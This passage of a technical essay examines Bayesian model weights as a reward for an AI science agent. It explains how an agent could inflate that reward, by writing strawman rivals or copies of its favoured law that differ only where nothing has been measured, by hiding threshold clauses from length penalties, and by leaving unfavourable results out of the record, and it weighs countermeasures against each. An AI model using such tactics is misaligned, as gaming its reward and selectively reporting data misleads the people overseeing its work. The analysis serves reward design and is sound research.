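Weighting hypotheses by their fit to existing data works only when there is enough data. Murphy's agent starts with three measurements of an enzyme, or two episodes from a simulated patient, so the weights may still be close to the priors. Unknown constants add to the problem, because their values have to be estimated from the same few observations that determine a hypothesis's weight.

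### How fast a bad rival loses weight

Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose a coin is fair and the rival says that it lands heads one time in ten. A head multiplies the odds for the fair coin by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Heads and tails are equally common, so the log odds grow on average by

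½ log₂(0.5/0.1) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.9) = 0.74 bits per toss,

or 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This rate is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the rival's.

Lowering the rival's weight from 0.5 to 0.01 requires odds of 99 to 1 against it, or 6.63 bits of evidence, which takes about nine tosses. If the rival hypothesis is instead that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, each toss provides only 0.029 bits on average, so it takes about 225 tosses.

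These are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. After nine tosses, the one-in-ten coin's weight is below 0.01 only if at least five were heads, which happens half the time. It takes 28 tosses for the weight to be 95% likely to be below 0.01. After 225 tosses, the 60% coin still has more weight than the fair coin in about 7% of runs. A tail on the first toss favors the wrong hypothesis, raising the one-in-ten coin's weight to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, and an agent could still earn up to 0.94 bits by refuting it.

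For measurements with Gaussian noise, the rate in nats is half the squared gap between the two predictions, with the gap measured in standard deviations of the noise. One reading is typically enough if the predictions are three standard deviations apart, but it takes about nine readings at one standard deviation and 920 at a tenth of a standard deviation. So a rival that one easy measurement would refute loses its weight quickly if the existing data include a few similar measurements.

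Giving a rival hypothesis a lower prior reduces the number of observations needed to discount it. If the rival starts at odds of 10 to 1 against, discounting it takes between four and five fewer tosses for the one-in-ten coin, and about 113 fewer for the 60% coin.

### The width of the parameter prior

Suppose four readings have an average of 1, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. One hypothesis says that the true mean is zero. The other says that the mean is unknown, with a normal parameter prior centred on zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of t. The Bayes factor in favour of the unknown mean is

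B = (1 + nt²)^(−1/2) · exp[(z²/2) · nt²/(1 + nt²)].

Here n is the number of readings, and z is the number of standard errors between their average and zero. The standard error is 1/√n, or 0.5, so z is 2. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives the inverse of this formula when the spread equals the noise. The results below assume equal prior probabilities for the hypotheses.

| Spread of the prior, t | Bayes factor for the unknown mean | Its weight | Its estimate of the mean | Most an experiment can earn |
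|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.89 bits |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.84 bits |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.22 bits |

The estimate of the mean hardly changes between the last two rows, but the weight falls by a factor of seven. A wide prior spreads the hypothesis's probability over means such as 50 or −80, which the data rule out. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) notes that this effect can surprise people who mostly use Bayesian methods for estimation, where the prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate. In a Bayes factor, the width remains as a multiplier however large the sample is.

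This sensitivity gives an agent another way to raise its reward. The agent could choose a spread of about 3.5 to give the two hypotheses equal weights, so that a decisive test between them could earn a full bit. An honest agent that uses a wide prior because it knows little about a constant lowers its hypothesis's weight. The loss multiplies across constants, so making the priors for three constants each ten times wider can cut a hypothesis's marginal likelihood by a factor of a thousand.

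### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

The same formula produces a well-known conflict between Bayes factors and significance tests. A significance test measures how often a result at least this far from zero would occur if the mean were zero. By convention, many researchers reject zero if that frequency is below 5%, which corresponds to z = 1.96. Robert calculates that if z is 1.96 after 16,818 readings, and the spread of the prior equals the noise, the probability that the mean is zero is 95%, so the Bayes factor strongly supports zero even though the test rejects it.

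Harold Jeffreys described this behaviour in 1939, and Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957. Cousins credits Maurice Bartlett with an important correction in the same year, which was that the result also depends on the width of the prior. When the prior is much wider than the standard error, the Bayes factor for zero is roughly

(t / standard error) · exp(−z²/2).

At a fixed z, more readings favour zero by shrinking the standard error, and a wider prior favours it by increasing t. Four readings with a prior spread of 100 give the same weights as 40,000 readings with a prior spread of 1. According to Cousins, some priors in particle physics are wide enough to leave zero ahead even when z is 4. That requires a prior about 3,000 times as wide as the standard error.

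Robert doesn't think the large-sample version of the paradox is a real problem, because z would not stay fixed as data accumulated. If the mean differs from zero, z keeps growing, and the Bayes factor and the significance test eventually agree. Robert is more concerned about the width of the prior, because as the width goes to infinity, the Bayes factor favours zero whatever the data are.

More data would therefore correct the weights in the four-reading example. If the average stayed at 1, the unknown-mean hypothesis would have the most weight after two readings with a spread of 1, after seven with a spread of 10, and after twelve with a spread of 100. Each tenfold increase in spread requires about five more readings, or about 460 more if the true mean is 0.1.

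*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) suggests avoiding the paradox by replacing "exactly zero" with a small interval, so that a single prior covers both hypotheses. If the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1, its probability after the four readings is 0.037, 0.022 and 0.022 for the three spreads, so the prior's spread hardly matters. The drawback is that a simple law gets no special credit. With a spread of 100, the interval starts with a probability of only 0.0008. That would be a poor starting point in physics, where Cousins says researchers often believe that a null hypothesis holds far more precisely than they can measure.

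### BIC with a handful of readings

BIC doesn't use the parameter prior, so for the four readings it gives the unknown-mean hypothesis a weight of 0.79 whatever the prior's spread. That weight is close to the exact answer only when the spread is about the same as the noise.

BIC is also a large-sample approximation, and Murphy's chemistry experiments use it with between three and 25 observations. For each free constant, BIC divides a hypothesis's fit by 5 when there are 25 observations but by only 1.7 when there are three, which is a weak penalty for a law flexible enough to fit almost any data.

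The form of BIC that estimates the noise from the misses has a more serious problem when a law fits every reading exactly. The sum of squared misses is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the law gets all the weight unless the program sets a minimum for the noise. This can often happen when there are three readings and the law has four unknown constants, like one in Murphy's benchmark that combines a textbook enzyme reaction with the effects of an inhibitor and of temperature. An agent could exploit this by writing a rival with as many constants as there are readings. Using a known noise level prevents the infinite score, but the penalty for each constant is still small.

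### Complex hypotheses start slowly

The marginal likelihood can err in the opposite direction, giving too little weight to a complex hypothesis that is true, because it counts the poor predictions the hypothesis made when there were too few data to estimate its constants well. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011) call this the **catch-up phenomenon** in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*.

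One example compares two models that predict the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* one character at a time. The simpler model uses only the previous character, and the more complex one uses the previous two. The book contains 84 different symbols, so the simpler model has 6,972 parameters to learn and the more complex one has 585,648.

Over the first 26,000 characters, the simpler model builds up a lead of about 7,200 bits. After that, the complex model predicts better, but it doesn't erase the lead until about character 58,000. For the 32,000 characters in between, nearly all the weight is on the model that now predicts worse. At the start of that stretch, the odds against the better predictor are about 2⁷²⁰⁰ to 1, so an agent would get almost no reward for an experiment that compared the two.

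The effect also occurs when the complex hypothesis is true and has only one extra parameter. Suppose the true mean is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is zero under the simple hypothesis. Van Erven and colleagues show that estimating the mean gives better predictions than assuming zero once there are more than 1/0.1², or 100, readings. But the true hypothesis gets more weight than the simple one only when (ln n)/n falls below 0.01, at about 650 readings. This calculation is approximate because it leaves out a constant that depends on the prior.

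A hypothesis with a low weight early on cannot recover if the system discards it. Murphy warns that shrinking the pool of models can remove one that would have become useful later.

### Switching between hypotheses

To fix this, Van Erven and colleagues put the prior on sequences of hypotheses instead of on single hypotheses. One sequence might use the simpler model for the first 26,000 characters and the complex one afterwards. They call the weighted average of all such sequences the **switch distribution**.

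1. Give a prior of 1/2 to never switching, 1/4 to switching once, 1/8 to switching twice, and so on.
2. Divide each of these among the possible switching times and the hypotheses used before and after each switch. Early switches get more than late ones.
3. Multiply each sequence's prior by the probability it gave to the existing data, and rescale.
4. Give each hypothesis a weight equal to the total for all the sequences that would use it to predict the next observation.

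In the *Alice* example, a single switch after 26,000 characters has a prior of about one in 2³³. This is a penalty of 33 bits, compared with the 7,200 bits the switch saves. The switch distribution starts to favour the complex model almost as soon as that model predicts better. With this prior, the switch distribution's total score is never more than 1 bit worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging's, because half the prior probability is on never switching.

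The benefit was smaller in simulations closer to a laboratory problem. Van Erven and colleagues generated noisy data from a cubic curve and compared polynomials of up to the sixth degree. Over 200 runs of 1,000 observations each, ordinary Bayesian weights and BIC needed more data than switching to identify the cubic. But every method's total prediction loss was only about 20 bits, so switching could not reduce it by much. The gap was wider when the true curve was a step, which no polynomial matches exactly. Bayesian weights and BIC then kept choosing polynomials that were too simple.

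In *Discussion on the paper*, Murray argues that the real cause of the catch-up phenomenon is a bad prior. The complex model in the *Alice* example treats every pair of characters separately, so it has almost no data to predict from when a pair is rare. Murray tried a version that also uses statistics from shorter contexts. After the first few characters, it consistently predicted better than both original models, and it eventually beat the switch distribution by about 50,000 bits.

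van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in an earlier version of the paper, had already responded to this kind of objection. They agree that a better model is preferable, but they doubt that people can find correct priors in practice. Murray also accepts that the phenomenon may be hard to avoid in fields that people have explored less than language modelling. That seems the right way to divide the cases. An agent studying a familiar kind of reaction can use a prior based on earlier reactions, but an agent in a new field has nothing to borrow from.

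In their comment *Catching up faster by switching sooner* (Xi'an, 2011), Xi'an and Nicolas Chopin agree that complex models often need more time before they perform well. But they object that switching computes the switching probabilities from all past data instead of assigning each part of the data to the relevant model. They suggest using a model with a genuine change point instead.

One side effect of using switching weights in a reward is that strawmen would never quite disappear, because some sequences switch to them only at the next observation, and no existing data count against those sequences. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the sequence that switches to the one-in-ten coin next has 1/40,400 of the prior of the one that stays with the fair coin, whereas the strawman's ordinary weight would typically be about 10⁻²². The extra reward from one such strawman would still be negligible.

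More importantly, these weights describe which hypothesis should predict the next observation best, not which one is true. They also depend on the order of the data, so the system would have to fix that order. I expect switching to be more useful for deciding which hypotheses to keep in the pool than for setting the reward.

### Reporting a range of weights

Kass and Raftery recommend checking how much a conclusion depends on the parameter priors. For the four readings, prior spreads between 1 and 100 give the unknown-mean hypothesis a weight between 0.04 and 0.69. A cautious training designer could compute the reward for each prior in a fixed range and give the agent the lowest. The agent could then earn at most 0.22 bits for a test between the two hypotheses, and it would gain nothing by choosing a convenient spread.

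This would penalize an honest agent most in a new field, where the plausible range is widest. An agent with good reason to use a spread of 1 would also lose most of its reward because someone else might have chosen 100. The amount of computing also grows quickly, since trying three widths for each of four constants requires 81 marginal likelihoods per hypothesis.

The range also doesn't show how uncertain the weight is for a hypothesis without free constants. After one tail, the one-in-ten coin has a weight of 0.64 and no parameter prior to vary, so its range is a single number, which makes the weight look certain.

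### Setting priors from physical units

Another option is to base each parameter prior on the scale of the quantity it describes. Suppose the four readings are distances in metres and every constant gets a normal prior with a spread of 1, whatever the units. The weight for the unknown mean is then 0.69. Recording the same distances in millimetres changes it to 0.50, and recording them in kilometres changes it to 0.004. A default prior therefore makes sense only if the system first expresses every quantity relative to a meaningful scale, such as the range of the instrument or the variation in earlier experiments.

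In established fields, researchers can often find such a scale. *Optimal experiment design for model selection in biochemical networks* (2014) used a prior that allowed a wide range of values without being so vague that the simplest model would always win. It compared four versions of a simulated biochemical network. Even with this prior, more data were needed, because all four versions fitted the 40 initial readings acceptably.

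In a new field, we may guess the scale of a prior wrong. A normal prior that is too narrow makes a true hypothesis gain weight more slowly, but enough data will correct this. A uniform prior with fixed bounds gives zero probability to every value outside them, so if the true constant lies there, no amount of data will recover it. I would therefore use a prior with long tails, even though it gives a hypothesis somewhat less weight when the guess about scale is right.

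### Leaving out the first observations

The system could also use the first few observations to learn each hypothesis's constants, and score the hypotheses only on the rest. Suppose the first of the four readings is 1 and the other three average 1. If the system doesn't score the first reading, the hypothesis with an unknown mean gets a weight of 0.71, 0.69 or 0.69 for prior spreads of 1, 10 and 100. The weights were 0.69, 0.27 and 0.04 when all four readings counted, so leaving one reading unscored removes nearly all the sensitivity to the prior.

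As with the coin, the answer now depends on which observations come first, unless the system averages over all possible choices as Fong and Holmes do.

The main drawback is that some observations must go unscored. A hypothesis usually needs at least one unscored observation for each unknown constant, and the comparison is fair only if the same observations go unscored for every hypothesis. In van Erven and colleagues' cubic example, the most flexible polynomial had seven constants, so scoring could start only after about seven observations. Murphy's agent starts with three observations, which would leave nothing to score for a law with four constants. The unscored observations also no longer count against strawmen. An agent could add a rival with many constants to make the system discard more evidence, unless the designer limits how many constants count.

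Leaving out observations could help with the catch-up phenomenon only if someone knows how many to leave out. Scoring *Alice* from character 26,000 onwards would favour the complex model almost immediately, but nobody could have known that number before running both models.

### Waiting for enough data

The simplest protection is to give no reward for telling hypotheses apart until the existing data reach some minimum. That minimum is hard to choose because it varies with the hypotheses. Nine tosses are about enough for the one-in-ten coin, but the 60% coin needs 225.

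The minimum should depend on the amount of data, not on how decisive the evidence is. The biochemical study treats a Bayes factor of 100 to 1 as decisive. If the agent had to wait for one hypothesis to beat all the others by that much, it would have only 0.08 bits left to earn from a pool of two hypotheses.

One possible guide for setting a minimum number of observations is the range of five to twenty per parameter that Kass and Raftery apply to the peak approximation. A law with four constants would then need between 20 and 80 observations, while Murphy's agent has a budget of only 25. A strict minimum could therefore leave an honest agent unrewarded for its whole budget. It would also withhold the reward for early experiments, which are often the most informative because the weights are still close to equal.

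The designer would do better to collect a first batch of data on a fixed schedule, before the agent earns any reward for discrimination. In Yuh and colleagues' fixed-pool test, 20 observations were usually enough to pick out the true law, so this batch may not always need to be large, at least when the pool includes the true law. If each experiment takes days or costs thousands of dollars, even 20 may be too many, and the designer would have to accept some reward for strawmen or rely more on the hypothesis priors.

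If the agent collects the first batch itself, it can reach any minimum number of observations by repeating its easiest measurement. Twenty readings at one distance would satisfy the rule, but they could not distinguish two force laws that predict the same force at that distance.

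## When the data do not cover the conditions in dispute

Even a thousand readings at one distance can't separate two force laws that agree there. An agent that earns a reward for telling hypotheses apart can create this situation on purpose by writing a rival that matches its favoured hypothesis wherever measurements exist and differs only where nobody has measured.

### A rival that copies the favourite

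Suppose the agent studies an enzyme. The reaction rate v rises with the concentration S of the substrate, the molecule the enzyme acts on, and then levels off:

v = V·S / (K + S).

V is the maximum rate and K is the concentration that gives half that rate. The agent has twenty readings at concentrations up to 3. The law fits them well with V = 10 and K = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent writes a rival hypothesis that follows the same law up to a concentration of 3 and predicts twice the law's rate at higher concentrations.

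For any values of V and K, the two hypotheses give the twenty readings the same probability. If they also share a parameter prior, their marginal likelihoods are identical, and equal hypothesis priors give each a weight of 0.5. At a concentration of 6, the favourite predicts a rate of 8.6 and the rival 17.1. These predictions differ by 17 standard deviations of the noise, so a single reading is enough to tell the hypotheses apart and earns almost 1 bit.

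The penalty for flexible hypotheses doesn't help. Even if the rival's multiplier were a free constant instead of 2, no reading would depend on it, so averaging over its possible values would leave the marginal likelihood unchanged. BIC would penalize the extra constant, but the agent can avoid the penalty by writing 2 in its place.

No single rival can earn more than 1 bit, because the entropy bound for two hypotheses is never higher. A copy guarantees equal weights on any data, and the agent can make its predictions differ as much as it likes. A serious rival usually fits a little better or worse than the favourite, and its predictions may be hard to distinguish from the favourite's. At a weight of 0.3, it could earn at most 0.88 bits. Writing a copy also requires no knowledge of chemistry, since the agent only adds one line to a program it has already written. Training on this reward would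 therefore favour writing copies.

Most of the protections against other strawmen also fail against the copy. The copy passes an absolute test of fit whenever the favourite does. Changing the width of the parameter prior changes both marginal likelihoods equally. A prior budget only slightly reduces what the agent gains from writing several copies. For example, if seven copies multiply the rate at concentrations above 3 by 2, 3 and so on up to 8, one reading at a concentration of 6 distinguishes all eight hypotheses. The agent earns 3 bits for that reading with equal priors, and still earns 2.4 bits if the seven copies share half the prior.

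The agent can also keep producing new copies. After the reading at 6, it can write a rival that departs from the law above 7, or only between two neighbouring readings, or only at an untried temperature. With a budget of 22 experiments, like that of Murphy's chemistry agent, an agent rewarded with data-fit weights could collect close to 22 bits and end with the law it started with.

### An honest dispute with the same weights

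Scientists also propose rival hypotheses that agree on all the existing data, and often they should. Yuh and colleagues give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme, either by competing with the substrate for the same site or by attaching somewhere else on the enzyme. Both mechanisms may fit the first measurements equally well, but adding a large amount of substrate distinguishes them.

The textbook rate laws show why:

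- competing for the site: v = V·S / (K·(1 + I/Kᵢ) + S)
- attaching elsewhere: v = V·S / ((K + S)·(1 + I/Kᵢ))

I is the concentration of the drug, and Kᵢ measures how much of it is needed. In this example, the dose is chosen so that 1 + I/Kᵢ = 2. When S is a hundredth of K, the drug cuts the rate to about half under both laws, and their predictions differ by only 0.5%. With 3% noise, favouring one law by 99 to 1 would take more than 300 readings there, even if all the constants were known. When S is 100 times K, the substrate crowds out a competing drug and the rate returns to 98% of V, but a drug that attaches elsewhere still holds it at about 50%.

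One mechanism predicts about twice the rate of the other at high concentrations, as the strawman did. With equal hypothesis priors, both pairs have weights close to 0.5, and both decisive experiments earn nearly 1 bit. The experiment on the drug deserves the reward because it would show how the drug works. A rule based only on predictions for the existing data can't give the two rivals different weights, so any difference must come from the hypothesis prior.

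### Why more data of the same kind cannot help

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives a general argument that copies always exist. Given any function that fits the data and any region the data don't reach, one can add a smooth bump to the function inside that region. The new function agrees with the old one on every observation but differs from it in that region. This works for any class of hypotheses rich enough to include such bumps, and a programming language is rich enough.

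McCormick also proves that collecting more data under the same conditions can't settle the dispute. If two mechanisms produce the same distribution of data, any procedure for choosing between them gives each answer equally often whichever mechanism is true. A procedure that is right 80% of the time when the first is true can be right at most 20% of the time when the second is true. Any procedure will therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two mechanisms, however large the sample.

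McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow seeds with plants that had wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring among themselves. His rule of inheritance predicts round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds in the next generation in the ratio 9:3:3:1. McCormick's rival hypothesis leaves out inheritance and models shape and colour as two independent weighted coin tosses, each giving the dominant trait with probability 3/4. It predicts exactly the same ratio.

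A simulated sample of 6,000 offspring therefore leaves the two hypotheses with equal weights. A testcross, which mates a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, can separate them. Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of the four kinds from this cross, while the coin hypothesis still predicts 9:3:3:1. The expected gain from the first seed is 0.09 bits. If Mendel's rule is true, however, each seed adds on average 0.42 bits of evidence for it, so a few dozen seeds are usually enough.

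### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Machine-written hypotheses can fit the data well and still describe the wrong mechanism, even when nobody is gaming a reward. McCormick thinks language models add another danger because they tend to present one fluent explanation when the data allow several. The proposed remedy is to report all the mechanisms that remain compatible with the data, along with at least one test that could rule out the favoured one. This is good advice for an honest agent, but an agent that writes copies would also appear to follow it perfectly, since each copy is compatible with the data and comes with a test.

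*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) gives a small example of the problem. AI agents studied simulated worlds in which some familiar physical laws had unfamiliar exponents. On a drag task, all five completed runs passed the prediction test, but only one recovered the true exponent. On a gravity task, four of five runs found an exponent close to the true one, but only one predicted orbits accurately over a long period, perhaps because small errors in the constants accumulated. Most of the planned runs had not yet taken place, so these rates could change.

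The same concern arises in psychology and neuroscience. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can predict people's behaviour well while misrepresenting how they think. Its system, DisCo, includes a component that removes parameters the data can't distinguish from one another. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* reports that the neuroscientist Tatiana Engel found that some of the models that best predicted neural data were the furthest from the system that had generated the data.

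Sometimes no permitted experiment can separate the explanations. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, describe an agent that checks for this. It computes how much each prediction changes when each constant in its model changes slightly. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the existing data can't determine that combination. The agent then checks whether any experiment of the same kind could. When progress stalls, the agent can therefore conclude one of three things:

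- the data are sufficient, and it should keep looking for a better law
- another experiment of the same kind would help
- no experiment of that kind can help

Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the check to DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark that grades both predictions and explanations. In two of its worlds, the explanation grade depended on a distinction that no permitted experiment could test. In those two worlds, all 15 models that predicted the motion accurately failed on explanation, compared with five of the nine that did so in worlds where the distinction was testable.

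Such disputes can't inflate a reward for expected information gain, because the reward is zero when hypotheses predict the same result for every possible experiment. But the check would not detect a copied rival. If the multiplier above a concentration of 3 is written as a constant, no existing reading depends on that constant, so the check would recommend a reading above 3. It would also recommend using more substrate to distinguish the two drug mechanisms. Both recommendations are correct, but they don't show which dispute is worth an experiment.

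### Goodman's new riddle of induction

Philosophers have discussed rivals of this kind since Nelson Goodman published *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* in 1955. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

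David Hume's older problem of induction is how to justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Goodman's riddle is which resemblance to expect, since things could stay green or stay grue, and either would resemble the past. The copied enzyme law has the same structure, with a concentration of 3 in place of the time t.

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial combination of two colours and a date by arguing that this depends on the starting vocabulary. He used a second word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise", and would find green the artificial one. The enzyme rival can be redescribed in the same way, using an adjusted rate that equals the measured rate up to a concentration of 3 and half of it above. Under the rival hypothesis,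 the adjusted rate follows one smooth law throughout, while the favourite has to be stated with a special clause at 3.

Goodman's own answer was **entrenchment**: we should prefer "green" to "grue" because people have used "green" in many predictions that came true and have hardly ever used "grue". For an enzyme, one could set the prior for a rate law with a sudden jump according to how often successful rate laws have contained one. This works well in a field with a long record, but a new field has little or none. Entrenchment also favours old terms over new ones that may be better.

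Willard Van Orman Quine appealed instead to **natural kinds**. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one and a blue one do, even though a green emerald examined before t and a blue one examined later are both grue. Quine suggested that natural selection had given people a sense of similarity that works reasonably well. But no selection pressure has favored a reliable sense of which enzyme concentrations are alike, so a scientist would have to get that from chemistry.

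Chemistry does help to choose between the hypotheses. Goodman's symmetry is perfect only if we consider little besides the colours and the date. Once we include the rest of science, "grue" would need matching changes to the physics of light and the structure of crystals. Similarly, a jump at a concentration of 3 would need something in the enzyme to change there. But the twenty readings contain none of that knowledge, so someone has to put it into the hypothesis prior.

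**Simplicity** is the easiest of these answers to quantify. McCormick accepts that it is often a useful guide but treats it as an assumption that a scientist should state, along with the alternatives it excludes.

### Charging for the extra clause

A description-length prior gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits:

p(m) ∝ 2^(−L(m)).

Suppose hypotheses are written in a language with 32 symbols, so each symbol takes 5 bits. The copied rival needs four more symbols than the favourite: a multiplication sign, the concentration, the number 3, and a function that equals 1 up to a threshold and 2 above it. These add 20 bits, which makes the rival about a million times less probable than the favourite. Because the two fit the data equally well, the weights keep that ratio.

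| Extra length of the rival | Odds for the favourite | Most an experiment can earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 1 bit |
| 5 bits | 32 to 1 | 0.20 bits |
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.011 bits |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.00002 bits |

Writing many copies hardly helps the agent. In a pool of 24 hypotheses, it could earn at most 0.0005 bits in total from 23 copies with 20 extra bits each.

The experiment with more substrate still earns nearly the full 1 bit for distinguishing the two drug mechanisms. Their formulas contain the same variables and operations, arranged differently, so they have the same length and their weights stay near 0.5. In this example, the prior separates cases that fit to the existing data could not.

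A prior based on length won't always separate a serious rival from a strawman, because it doesn't depend on whether a hypothesis's extra symbols describe a plausible chemical process or an arbitrary jump. A serious rival with one more interaction than the favourite might also need four more symbols, and it would then lose as much weight as the strawman.

### Ways around the charge

The length that the clause adds depends on the language. If the language has no ready-made threshold function, the agent must write out a condition and two alternatives, which takes seven symbols and 35 bits. In a language based on the adjusted rate, the favourite needs the clause instead, so the rival is shorter. A hypothesis's lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but such a program would normally be far longer than 20 bits, so this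 bound is useless here. Whoever designs the training should choose the language before the agent writes anything.

Even in a fixed language, the agent could hide a special case by multiplying the original law by S/3 rounded up to a whole number. This factor is 1 for concentrations up to 3 and doubles to 2 for those between 3 and 6, with no "if" in the program for a reviewer to notice. It adds five symbols, which still add 25 bits to the program's length when counted properly.

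Moving the clause out of the count is more effective. If a call to a helper function counts as one symbol whatever the function contains, the agent can put each hypothesis in its own helper. Both hypotheses are then 5 bits long and have equal weights. The count therefore has to include the code of every helper and the digits of every constant.

The agent could also lengthen its favoured formula. Suppose this formula multiplies the rate by 1.01 above a concentration of 3, and the rival multiplies it by 2.01. The two formulas have the same length and fit the data equally well, so the decisive test earns a full bit again. The length penalty works only if the pool also contains the plain law, and the agent has no reason to include it.

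The system could add the plain law automatically by deleting one part at a time from each hypothesis in the pool and adding each shortened version to the pool. Deleting the clause from either hypothesis gives the plain law, which fits the twenty readings just as well. If the clause adds 20 bits to a hypothesis's length, the plain law gets nearly all the weight, and the whole pool can earn only about 0.00004 bits. Shortened versions of an honest hypothesis would do less harm, because deleting a part that matters makes the fit worse. If the data include the drug, for example, a law without the drug would fit them badly. But if the data don't yet show whether a part matters, the shortened version would take weight from an honest hypothesis too.

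### Laws that really do change

Some true laws have thresholds. Water is liquid at 10, 20 and 30 degrees but freezes at zero, and a smooth flow becomes turbulent above a certain speed. An enzyme could speed up at high substrate concentrations because a second substrate molecule attaches to it. A preference for simple hypotheses can therefore mislead. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues ask in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* whether scientists should still rely on simplicity as much, given recent successes with complex models.

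A penalty of 20 bits would not stop an agent from accepting a real threshold once it had the right data. If the enzyme's rate doubled above a concentration of 3, a single reading at 6 would typically provide about 200 bits of evidence for the rival hypothesis, ten times the penalty. But because of the penalty, the agent would receive almost no reward for taking that reading, so it might never discover the threshold.

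A smaller penalty would restore some of the incentive, but for strawmen as well as real thresholds. It seems better for the designer to reserve part of the budget for conditions outside the range of the existing data and choose them by a fixed rule. A reading at a concentration of 6 would then be taken whether or not anyone had written a rival that predicted a surprise there, and the agent would gain nothing by writing one.

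Data cannot cover every condition when an experiment has many settings. Murphy's enzyme reactions have seven. Trying a low and a high value of each setting, one at a time, would take 14 of the agent's 22 experiments. Trying every combination of low and high values would take 128, and the values in between would still be untested.

Partial coverage still makes a copy of the favourite longer to describe, and so less probable under a description-length prior. When all the readings lie below 3, one number is enough to specify where the copy departs from the favourite. When there are readings on both sides of a gap, specifying the gap takes two numbers, and each needs more digits as the gap narrows. If the readings cover the full range of each setting separately, the description must also specify a combination of settings.

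## When the existing data were selectively chosen

An agent usually decides which experiments to run, and it may also decide which results to record. Choosing experiments based on earlier results does not distort the weights, as long as the agent records every outcome and the pool contains the true hypothesis. But if the agent chooses which outcomes to record, a refuted hypothesis can seem plausible again.

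### Choosing experiments and keeping every result

Suppose an agent measures the force between two bodies at one metre and, because of what it finds, measures next at two metres. Under hypothesis m, the probability of the whole record has two factors for each experiment, one for the choice of the conditions xᵢ and one for the outcome yᵢ:

p(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ | m) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | hᵢ) · p(yᵢ | xᵢ, hᵢ, m).

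Here hᵢ is everything in the record before experiment i. The agent can use that record however it likes, including by computing weights from it, but it has no other access to which hypothesis is true. The choice factor p(xᵢ | hᵢ) therefore doesn't contain m. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a Bayes factor and cancels:

p(D | m₁) / p(D | m₂) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, hᵢ, m₁) / p(yᵢ | xᵢ, hᵢ, m₂).

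The decision to stop collecting data cancels in the same way. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, also concluded that Bayesian inference needs no correction for choosing experiments adaptively. The argument fails if the agent bases these choices on information missing from the record, such as a trial measurement it never wrote down.

An agent that keeps every result gains little by choosing when to stop. Suppose the data favour the true hypothesis over a rival by 87 to 1. The rival's odds stay the same on average after each new measurement, so the chance that they climb from 1/87 to 1 is at most 1 in 87, however long the agent continues.

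### Keeping only some results

Suppose 20 tosses of a coin give ten heads and ten tails. The favourite hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the rival is that it lands heads 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the rival's odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With equal hypothesis priors, the rival's odds after all 20 tosses are 1.6¹⁰ × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0115. Its weight is therefore 0.011, and the entropy bound limits the reward for testing it to 0.09 bits.

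Now suppose the agent leaves six of the tails out of the record. The odds become 1.6¹⁰ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.8, which raises the rival's weight to 0.74 and the limit to 0.83 bits.

The **face-value likelihood** treats the reported data as if nobody had selected them. *Likelihood and Bayesian Inference from Selectively Reported Data* (Dawid and Dickey, 1977) investigates how selection should modify this likelihood and derives conditions under which it needs no modification.

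The correction requires the selection rule. Let I say which outcomes the agent kept. *Missing Information and Selection Effects* multiplies the probability of the complete data by the probability that the rule would keep exactly that set. Since nobody can see the dropped outcomes, the calculation then adds up all the values they could have had:

p(y_kept, I | m) = Σ p(y_kept, y_dropped | m) · P(I | y_kept, y_dropped),

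where the sum runs over the possible values of y_dropped. If the last factor doesn't depend on those values, and the rule is the same whichever hypothesis is true, the factor comes out of the sum and cancels from the Bayes factor. Statisticians then call the selection **ignorable**. A power cut that wipes out six random tosses is ignorable, but a rule that drops tails is not.

Rubin's *Inference and missing data* (1976) set out the general conditions under which Bayesian inference can ignore the process that causes missing data. One is that the data are "missing at random", which roughly means that the chance of the observed pattern of gaps doesn't depend on the missing values. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complain in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that later writers used the term inconsistently, so it's safer to check the formula a paper uses than to rely on the term.

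If nobody knows how many outcomes are missing, one can instead correct the probability of each outcome that remains:

p(y | kept, m) = s(y) · p(y | m) / Σ s(y′) · p(y′ | m),

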